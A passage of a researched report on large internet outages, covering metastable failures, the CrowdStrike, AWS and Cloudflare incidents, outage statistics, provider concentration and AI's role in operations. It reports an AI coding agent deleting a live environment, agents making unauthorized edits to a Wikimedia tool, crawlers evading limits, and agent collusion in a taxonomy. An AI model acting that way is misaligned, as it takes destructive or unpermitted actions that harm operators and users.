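The same account covers failures that don't look like overload. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, a program called a cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server missed its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their signals too. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake, so the load on the remaining servers rose further. By the time the replacements were ready, so few servers were active that the replacements became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

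Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements have had time to wake. They proved that it always restores the required number of active servers if the crashes eventually stop and servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough are running. The proof doesn't require the designer to know that busy servers miss their signals. But it applies to a model of the platform, and real servers may stay overloaded for a while as they work through a backlog.

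### What engineers can and cannot predict

Alvaro's group built a tool that maps which way the queue and the retries tend to move from any starting point. The map takes milliseconds to draw and shows whether a system has a region where it could get stuck. A slower calculation, which takes up to a few hours, estimates how long recovery would take. Like May's analysis of ecosystems, it can use eigenvalues. Here an eigenvalue very close to zero indicates a very slow change, such as the escape from a full queue. For example, a rate of 0.001 per second means an average wait of about 1,000 seconds.

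At a large cloud company, Alvaro and colleagues found that models of three servers or fewer could reproduce many metastable problems, and that engineers could find these problems within hours instead of weeks. A load test on a real service can take a day or more to set up and run, so nobody can try every combination of settings that way. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a simple model and checking its predictions in increasingly realistic simulations.

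The predictions depend on fitting the model carefully. Alvaro and colleagues had to raise its timeout from 9 seconds to about 10.5 seconds to match a detailed simulation of the single server. The simulation also only approximates a real service, whose traffic and software change from week to week.

Knowing what to model is a harder problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a data centre where the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A program that managed temperature put the server to sleep. The program that distributed work treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more, which kept it hot. This feedback loop depended on the room's temperature, which software designers rarely include in their models.

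Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, a system without a circle of mutual disturbance cannot have a metastable failure. Engineers can therefore search for possible failures by checking how each part affects its neighbours, without testing every combination of parts, and software could do much of the checking. But someone must first describe each part and its connections correctly, and the air-conditioning case shows how easy it is to leave one out. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a "modest first step". Bronson and colleagues had described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem, and it mostly remains one for large services.

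Even so, this work makes part of what Perrow called interactive complexity an ordinary engineering problem. His definition depends on what designers fail to foresee, and a loop they can draw, simulate and interrupt is no longer unforeseen. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare such loops with deadlock, in which programs wait for one another indefinitely. Programmers now have standard methods for preventing deadlocks, such as having every program request shared resources in the same order. For retry storms, the evidence favours Leveson's confidence in better design.

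The remedies are easiest to apply when one company controls the whole loop. If a client company's software retries requests to a provider's, the client may not know how much spare capacity the provider has, and the provider can't make the client wait longer between attempts. The provider can still throttle the traffic, but then it has to choose which customers to refuse.

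## 2024 and 2025: three global outages and what outage statistics show

Between July 2024 and November 2025, faults at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare disrupted services around the world. Each company published an account detailed enough to separate the original fault from what made it spread.

### CrowdStrike: the missing 21st value

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and monitors for signs of attack. The company regularly sends it small files describing what to detect. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature introduced in February 2024 allowed these files to refer to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every file accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never read it. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value there. The program tried to read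 past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's tests had missed this defect because they also accepted anything in the 21st place. The program that checked new files treated all 21 values as available. CrowdStrike then released the file to customers without trying it on a small group first. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

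The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, better described as a simple bug that reached many machines than as a system accident in Perrow's sense. Several faults did have to combine, and CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of issues. But an engineer who knew that one file could crash the program, and that every customer would receive it at about the same time, would have predicted the result. The machines also had little effect on one another, since each would have crashed even if it had been the only one.

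### AWS: an empty address and a long recovery

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, in the data centres of northern Virginia. Software there lost the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the loss to the automated system that keeps such addresses up to date.

One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB's servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that the loss of one does not stop the updates. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

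1. Enactor A checked that its plan, number 100, was newer than the one in use. It began to update a list of addresses but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner went on producing plans. Enactor B picked up number 150 and quickly applied it to every address.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. Enactor B began its routine clean-up and deleted all plans much older than its own, including number 100. This emptied the address record.
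5. With its active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state, and none of the Enactors could apply a new plan. Engineers had to repair the record themselves.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. In the ARPANET collapse of 1980, machines also mistook an old update for a new one, but corrupted data caused that error.

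Engineers found the fault within an hour and restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours because the recovery overloaded other systems.

The first was the program that manages the physical servers behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and must confirm that lease every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, and a server without one could not take new virtual machines. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

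Suppose a manager can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If 50,000 servers need leases at once, the first 10,000 succeed. The other attempts expire before their turn, but the manager still spends time processing them while new attempts join the back of the queue. In the actual outage, the managers entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse". This was a metastable failure, and AWS had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the managers, which cleared their queues. The leases were restored by 5:28.

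The backlog then moved to the system that gives new virtual machines their network settings. Health checks began testing healthy machines before their settings had arrived, and rejected them. The machines repeatedly went out of service and came back, which overloaded the health checks and set off an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned the failover off, which ended the connection errors.

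Of the three outages, this one fits Perrow's theory best. A race condition is an ordinary kind of bug, and an engineer who knew about it could have predicted that DynamoDB would go down and take other services with it. The collapse of the lease system and the false alarms in the health checks would have been much harder to predict. As with Facebook in 2021, complexity explains how long the outage lasted better than how it began. The system still had some slack, since virtual machines that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach them.

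AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. Researchers who study metastable failures recommend measures like the last one.

### Cloudflare: a file that was too long

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network to react quickly to new attacks.

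At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file. Cloudflare (2025) explains that they wanted finer control over who could run which queries. The change also made a second set of tables visible to the program that built the file. That program had never specified which set it wanted, so it began to list features more than once. Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software treated this as a fatal error and crashed. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple it.)

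Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because they were updating the database in stages, so a new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and there had recently been a series of very large attacks. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineers were working from misleading signs. They took about two hours to become confident that the file was responsible, then less than an hour to replace it. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06.

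Other reactions made the outage worse. Debugging tools used so much processing power to record the errors that they slowed the network, much as Spotify's logging had done in 2013. After engineers replaced the file, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed the page where customers manage their settings. Cloudflare was also running an older version of the traffic software, which failed differently. Instead of crashing, it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away people too.

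The most important latent defect was relatively simple. An oversized file could crash the software on machines across the network. Anyone who knew this, and knew how fast the files spread, would have expected a wide outage, even though it would have been hard to foresee that a database permission could stop web traffic. The case is closer to CrowdStrike's than to AWS's.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent these files out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. This speed protects customers on most days but leaves little time to notice a bad file. After their outages, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases, and Cloudflare began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and built tools for safer configuration changes. In February 2026, before Cloudflare had finished this work, a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100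 blocks of customers' internet addresses (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*).

### Small errors that nobody tested

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) described similar failures 11 years before Cloudflare's outage. It examined 198 failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data on many machines. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. In 92% of these, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly.

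Simple tests could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the code for handling the error was empty, shut everything down too readily, or contained a note such as "TODO". One such unfinished piece of code took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake.

Of the 198 failures, 77% required more than one event, and in most of those the order of events mattered. Engineers cannot test every possible sequence, but they can test how a program responds to an error without knowing what will cause it. Yuan and colleagues also found that 98% of the failures could occur on three machines or fewer.

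This is good evidence that careful engineering can prevent many failures that seem to result from complexity. But Yuan's sample came from the programs' bug reports and leaves out most mistakes by operators. It also leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so it cannot be used to estimate how often error handling fails. The AWS race condition would have been harder to catch, because timing bugs may not appear even when a tester repeats the same steps.

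Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, searched news stories and company reports for outages at 32 popular internet services and found 597 between 2009 and 2015. The reports gave no cause for 355 of these. Among the identified causes, upgrades made up 16%, network problems 15% and software bugs 15%. Security attacks made up only 5%, which supports the claim that large outages happen without attackers.

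Gunawi's group studied why services with so many spare parts still failed. They found that a spare helps only if the system notices the fault, the failover works and the spare is sound, and that failures at each of these steps had caused outages. In some cases, the main and backup equipment ran software with the same bug. Such failures still happen, and Haranas reports one from October 2026. An underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and a mistake in the switchover logic helped turn this into an outage of about six hours.

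Gunawi and colleagues found no sign that services have fewer outages as they mature, and suggested that more users bring more complexity. But they noted that the press pays more attention to large, established services, so their counts cannot show whether complexity raises the risk of outages.

### Are outages becoming more frequent or more severe?

*The Internet Keeps Crashing Because We Tried to Gentrify a Jungle* (Karpf) states a common view that outages are getting more severe but are about as frequent as before, and gives no statistics for it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, has surveyed their operators every year since before 2020. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) combines these surveys with a database of publicly reported outages. *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* (Jain, 2026) reports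 figures from Parametrix, an outage insurer that monitors cloud services directly.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators with an impactful outage in the past three years | 74% (2020) | 50% (2025) | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Publicly reported outages | 118 (2020) | 122 (2025) | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Hours of critical cloud downtime | 244.8 (2024) | 175.3 (2025) | Jain |
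| Share of operators' worst outages rated serious or severe | 9% (2024) | 10% (2025) | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Share of publicly reported outages rated serious or severe | 31% (2024) | 34% (2025) | Donnellan and colleagues |

The typical operator now has outages less often. The survey figure fell every year from 2020 to 2025, though more slowly towards the end. Part of the fall may come from companies moving work to the cloud, where an outage is the cloud provider's rather than their own. Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026) reports that the total number of outages is still rising because there are more data centres. If the number of data centres doubles while the rate of outages falls by a third, the total rises by a third. The falling rate is evidence against the claim that growing complexity makes failures more likely, but the total also affects the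 public.

Outage duration shows no clear trend. Parametrix's *“Critical” cloud service outages up by nearly one fifth in 2024* (2025) reported that critical interruptions at the three largest cloud companies were more common and lasted longer than in 2023. Total downtime fell a year later. A few events can decide such totals, since six outages made up nearly 100 hours of the downtime in 2024. The share of publicly reported outages lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years, but Donnellan and colleagues attribute this partly to physical damage to fibre and undersea cables, which takes a long time to repair and is not a failure through complexity.

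Severity is the hardest to judge. Operators' own severity ratings barely changed, but the public database lists about 41 serious or severe outages in 2025 (34% of 122), compared with the 15 to 20 that Donnellan's team considers normal for most years. This may be a real increase, but the team rates the accuracy of public reports as poor, and the media now cover outages more closely.

None of these sources provides a long-term record of how many people or organisations outages affect. Parametrix's *Critical Cloud Outage Events Down in 2025, But Outage Risk Remains Significant* calls the AWS outage the biggest event the company has recorded, even though total downtime fell that year. Estimates for single events are also rough. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites an estimate that the AWS outage affected over 70,000 organisations and cost insurers between $38 million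 and $581 million.

The common view therefore overstates how often outages happen, at least per operator. It may be right about how widely they spread, but the evidence for that is mostly a few very large events. These figures also end before the outages of November 2026.

The statistics provide even less evidence about complexity as a cause. Donnellan's team write that outages increasingly come from interactions between systems, but their survey sorts outages into categories such as power (45% of the latest impactful outages at data centres) and does not count interactions. Dubie, summarising the monitoring company ThousandEyes' list of major 2025 outages, also points to configuration changes and longer chains of dependency, but the list covers only the worst cases. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 87% of operators who had suffered an impactful outage thought that better management, processes or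 configuration could have prevented it. This supports Leveson more than Perrow, though people tend to find accidents more preventable in hindsight.

AI services are too new to show a long-term trend, but they fail often. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of outages, lists 709 disruptions at 17 AI model providers between January 2025 and October 2026, counting only those that lasted from one hour to a day. That is about two per company per month, and they lasted 3.6 hours on average.

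### Concentration as another explanation

Outages can become rarer but larger when more customers use the same few providers, even if no system becomes more complex. Suppose there are 1,000 websites and every hosting company has one outage a year. If 100 companies host ten websites each, there are 100 outages a year and each affects ten sites. If two companies host 500 each, there are two outages a year and each affects half the sites. In both cases, each website goes down once a year.

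Large providers may also be more reliable than small ones, which would benefit each customer. But society may still be worse off if a shop, its bank and its delivery company all stop at once, because none can replace another.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies to the servers behind AI agents' tools. If sᵢ is the share of provider i, the index is

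H = Σ sᵢ²

This is also the chance that two websites picked at random use the same provider. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) measured hosting in 150 countries. Thailand was the most concentrated, with one provider hosting 60% of the top websites, so its H is at least 0.36 (0.6²). Iran was the least concentrated, with no provider hosting more than 14%, so its H is at most 0.14. Low concentration does not make a country's internet dependable, as Cloudflare recorded a nationwide shutdown in Iran in early 2026.

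Commuri (2026), in *The State as Tenant*, argues that the link between concentration and severity is structural. The combined market share of AWS, Microsoft and Google rose from about 58% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while significant outage hours rose from about 80 a year to over 150. But market share rose only five points while outage hours nearly doubled, and many other things changed over the same years. Outage hours also measure how long outages last, whereas concentration should mainly affect how many users and services they disrupt.

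The three outages give better evidence of how concentration and complexity differ as causes. Concentration explains almost all of the CrowdStrike outage's reach and much of the Cloudflare outage's. At AWS, concentration explains why so many organisations were affected, while complexity explains why a fault that engineers repaired in under three hours disrupted them for more than 14.

Concentration can also go unnoticed within a single company. AWS divides its cloud into regions so that they can fail separately, but for over an hour and a half, some customers around the world could not query one of its databases because the database software relied on a service in Virginia. Google Cloud had a wider failure in June 2025. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), an error in the system that authorises requests spread through a database copied worldwide and disrupted more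 than 40 regions for seven hours. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that even customers who had planned to switch to another region probably lost service in such outages.

Using two cloud companies would protect against many of these failures, but it is expensive. Few customers can press a provider for stronger safeguards instead, and smaller firms have especially little bargaining power, according to *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025). In Uptime's 2026 survey, only 39% of operators included systemic risk from other companies in their assessments.

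Spreading a service over several sites or companies also adds complexity, because software has to keep the copies synchronized and decide when to switch between them. Donnellan and colleagues warn that this can introduce unnoticed weaknesses. AWS ran three independent Enactors for resilience, and its outage began when two of them interfered with each other.

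## 2025 and 2026: AI as operator, component and user of the internet

The programs that emptied AWS's address record in October 2025 followed fixed rules. By the end of that year, AWS engineers were also letting AI agents, which work out their own steps, change running systems. Other companies were building AI models into their products, and AI crawlers were putting heavy loads on other people's websites.

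### Kiro deletes an environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a system customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter.

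Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. By default, Kiro asks for permission before it acts, but Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The region was one of two in mainland China.

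These accounts are compatible, since the agent planned the deletion and the access controls did not stop it. The Decoder reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and did not require the usual second approval. Amazon has since made peer review compulsory for access to running systems. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

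An engineer who knew that an agent could delete a live system without a second approval would have predicted an outage, and one senior AWS employee called the failures "entirely foreseeable". The Kiro incident is therefore good evidence that an agent with too much access can cause an outage, but it does little to support the claim that AI makes networks fail through complexity.

Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that AWS employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

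### An outdated page at Amazon's shop

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this reference was removed before the meeting.

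Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki.

Even by Amazon's account, this failure fits Cook's description of complex systems better than the Kiro failure did. The outdated page was a latent defect, harmless until an agent used it and an engineer trusted the answer. Someone reading the page directly might have noticed its age, but an agent can leave out that clue when it gives advice. According to internal documents, the executive in charge planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. In Perrow's terms, this would loosen the coupling. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

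### Do AI-assisted changes fail more often?

A few incidents at one company aren't enough to answer this question. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the annual report of a Google research group, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. It measures throughput by how quickly and how often teams release changes, and instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. In the 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% more instability and 1.5% lower throughput. In the 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability.

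If the number of releases and the failure rate both rise, failures increase faster than either. Suppose a team makes 100 releases a month and 10 fail. If it then makes 120 releases and the failure rate rises to 11%, about 13 fail. DORA looked for evidence that AI limits the harm from this extra instability by letting teams repair failures faster, and found none.

The survey compares different people at one point in time, so it can't show that AI caused the instability. Teams with troublesome software may turn to AI more. It also relies on people's own judgements, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Most importantly for 2026, 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent that works without direct oversight, so the survey mainly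 measures the effects of chatbots and code suggestions. Most failed releases are also far smaller than the outages that make the news.

Automatic records don't rely on self-reporting. CircleCI (2026), a company that builds and tests other companies' software, analysed nearly 28 million automated runs from over 22,000 organisations in September 2025. Average activity had grown 59% in a year, but the median team's only 4%.

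CircleCI reported that success rates on the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which teams usually release, fell from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024 to 70.8% in the first quarter of 2026. They rose to 76.7% in the second quarter. The failure rate therefore roughly doubled, from about 15% to 29%, and then fell to 23%. In August 2026, success rates were still recovering and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026).

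A failed test usually means a team caught a defect before it reached users, and teams were also running more checks per change. These figures therefore don't measure how many defects teams missed, but they suggest that the trouble of early 2026 was partly temporary.

The newsletter also describes a build-up of unfinished work. Activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes separately, had risen 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on the main branch. If a team's unfinished changes increase from 20 to 40, the number of pairs that might conflict rises from 190 to 780. More conflicts could mean more failures of the kind Perrow described, but nobody has shown that these conflicts have caused more outages.

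Other evidence comes from companies that sell tools for managing software. In a Harness (2026) survey of 700 engineers and managers, teams that used AI coding tools several times a day reported taking an average of 7.6 hours to recover from incidents, compared with 6.3 hours for teams that used them weekly. But the heavy users were three times as likely to release software at least daily, so they probably differed in other ways too. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that volume rose and quality fell at every later stage of the work in the organisations it studied.

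Researchers have measured a link between AI use and unstable releases, but its cause is uncertain. The idea that unstable releases lead to larger outages is still conjecture.

### When a model provider fails

Engineers were worrying about AI as a component long before chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) at Google described how machine learning creates undocumented dependencies, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, one team may use the scores from another team's fraud model to rank sellers without telling the fraud team. If the fraud team recalibrates its model, the rankings change and neither team knows why.

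Many companies now rent a model from a provider instead of training one. When the provider fails, every product that relies on it alone loses that function. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and the connection through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI's report on the incident attributes this to a new program meant to improve reliability by monitoring its servers:

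1. The program made every server send demanding requests to the control system that manages the servers. The cost of each request grew with the number of servers.
2. OpenAI had tested the program on a smaller group of servers, where it caused no trouble. On the largest groups, the requests overwhelmed the control system.
3. The servers also needed the control system to find one another's addresses. They kept recent addresses in memory, which hid the fault for a while, so the installation continued.
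4. Engineers soon found the cause, but they needed the overloaded control system to remove the program.

If n servers each send a request that takes work proportional to n, the total load grows with n². Ten times as many servers produce a hundred times the load, which is why a small test was misleading. As in Facebook's 2021 outage, the fault also disabled the systems needed to repair it.

The disruptions in the AIDA registry add up to about 150 hours per provider over 22 months, or just under 1% of the time. As a rough estimate, if every disruption had stopped the whole service, a product that relied on one provider would have been down for about 82 hours a year. With a second provider that failed independently, both would have been down at the same time for less than an hour a year.

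However, providers don't always fail independently. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though neither company confirmed this. Providers also share suppliers. Jacobs notes that the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT.

A backup also helps only if something detects the failure, as Gunawi and colleagues found with other cloud services. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers while continuing to run, a kind of failure Doyle and colleagues had called "failing on". By Anthropic's account, one bug sent some short requests to servers meant for very long documents. At first it affected less than 1% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16%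 in the worst hour. Software that switches providers when it receives an error message would not have switched.

### Crawlers that do not slow down

Bots made more than half of the page requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has found that bots account for a larger share of the cost of serving traffic than of requests.

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate on a Wikimedia site. Network traffic doubled, filling some of the Wikimedia Foundation's internet connections for about an hour. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) write in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that this should not have been a problem, but the bandwidth used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated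 programs were collecting images for AI models.

Steady growth in traffic reduces the capacity left for surges. Suppose a connection can carry 240 units of traffic and normally carries 100. If a big news event adds another 100, the connection can handle the total of 200. But if crawlers have raised normal traffic to 150, the same event brings the total to 250, which is more than the connection can carry.

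Crawlers also make caches less effective. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them. Crawlers also request unpopular pages, which its core data centres have to supply. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore more than three times as likely as a human's to be resource-intensive. If the share of requests served by a cache falls from 90% to 80%, the load on the machines behind it doubles, even if the total number of requests stays the same.

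Older crawlers, such as those of search engines, slowed down when a server returned errors. Many of the new ones send requests as fast as they can, imitate ordinary browsers and evade limits, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). Some hide behind people's home internet connections. This behavior is close to what Floyd feared in 2000. TCP still slows each connection when packets are lost, but it can't stop a crawler from opening more connections or requesting pages that take a lot of computing to produce.

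In May 2026, a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, had a partial outage. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation later traced hundreds of thousands of queries to OpenAI agents and said they may have contributed to the outage. The agents also made a few "potentially malicious" edits to a citation tool's settings, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. The foundation found no evidence that the agents coordinated through its systems or compromised its data.

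The extra load on Wikimedia has been measured, but we know only that the agents may have contributed to the May outage. Wikimedia's own choices may also have added to the load. A contributor to The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to fetch them one by one. Mueller replied that bots also collect material that is available in bulk. By March 2026, the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, which is expensive but has kept Wikipedia running.

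### Agents that start again after an outage

An outage can leave an agent without confirmation that its last action succeeded. Suppose it requests ten servers from a cloud company and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If it sends the request again when the service returns, its owner may end up with twenty servers. Payment systems avoid this kind of duplication by giving each request a unique number, so that a repeated request counts only once. An agent that writes the request again from scratch may give it a new number, and the request would then count twice.

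Agents could also multiply retries. If a program tries each request up to three times, and an agent responds to failure by running the program up to three times, one request can become nine. By Huang and colleagues' rule, a service that can handle 300 requests a second is certain to recover from an overload only if its normal load is below 300 divided by the maximum number of tries per request. That limit is 100 requests a second with the program alone, about 33 with the agent, and about 11 if a second agent supervises the first and runs the whole task up to three times.

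This danger is conjecture. None of the outages described so far began with agents repeating unfinished work. A well-designed agent might behave better than an ordinary program, because it could check whether the servers already existed, read the provider's status page and wait. Laboratory studies have begun to test how groups of agents behave when things go wrong.

### Finding defects before they cause failures

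AI can also remove the defects that outages depend on. The clearest measurements come from tests with a known number of planted defects. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the organisers planted 70 security flaws in widely used open-source programs. The competing AI systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. At that price, engineers can examine far more combinations of faults than before, though Perrow thought no one could examine them all in advance. Finding a flaw can also set off a risky rush to install the repair.

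Mathematical proof goes further than searching for bugs because it can rule out a whole class of error. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

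Proofs of this kind would help with some of the earlier failures more than others. CrowdStrike's program crashed because it read past the end of a list, a mistake that a proof of memory safety rules out. A proof that NATS's software met its design document would have exposed the missing code for duplicate waypoints. Engineers would have had to describe how the Planner and the Enactors could interrupt one another, and how the lease system would behave afterwards, to rule out the AWS outage. They can prove such properties too, but they must first think of the interaction.

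AI may also help with simpler work, such as writing basic tests. These tests could have caught most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. They are tedious to write, but an agent can write them easily. This should prevent outages, but no one has yet compared outage rates before and after companies adopted AI-written tests or proofs. The benefit to the internet as a whole is therefore still conjecture, as is the harm from AI-written changes.

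### AI in incident response

When a large service fails, engineers often have to work out which of thousands of recent changes caused it. In 2024, Meta described a system that uses simple rules to narrow the list to a few hundred changes, then uses a language model to rank them and suggest five. In tests on past incidents involving Meta's web software, the system identified the cause 42% of the time, using only what engineers had known when the investigation began. The model was small by 2024 standards, so current ones would probably do better.

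A tool like Meta's might have shortened Cloudflare's search for the faulty file in November 2025. But Meta measured how often its system was right and did not report how much it shortened outages. A wrong suggestion could also delay the repair, as the suspicion of an attack did at Cloudflare.

An AI assistant is no help if it fails along with the system it is supposed to repair. Engineers relying on ChatGPT during the AWS outage of October 2025 might have lost access to it while they still needed it. Meta's engineers restarted their scheduler with tools that did not depend on the scheduler. Similarly, a company that depends on AI to diagnose failures would need a copy of the AI that runs outside its own cloud.

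## 2025 and 2026: experiments on groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't. One agent's mistake may pass to others that read its work, which is a cascading failure spread by bad data. Many agents may also make the same mistake at once, which is a common-mode failure. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure both by planting errors in small groups of agents and tracking the results.

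### A list of what can go wrong

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents and their owners want. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, as when two agents repairing one server undo each other's changes. In conflict, agents have different goals, as when two companies' agents compete for the same scarce computing power. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for instance by keeping prices high. The taxonomy also names seven conditions that can lead to these failures:

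| Risk factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss chances to cooperate |
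| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers |

Only the last of these requires an attacker. Failure through complexity belongs mainly under destabilising dynamics and under network effects, which Hammond and colleagues say include both spreading errors and correlated failures. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents another taxonomy, built partly from imagined scenarios, including a power grid in which trading agents follow one another and make the market volatile. Such lists help researchers decide what to test but can't show how likely any of the failures is.

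### How an error spreads

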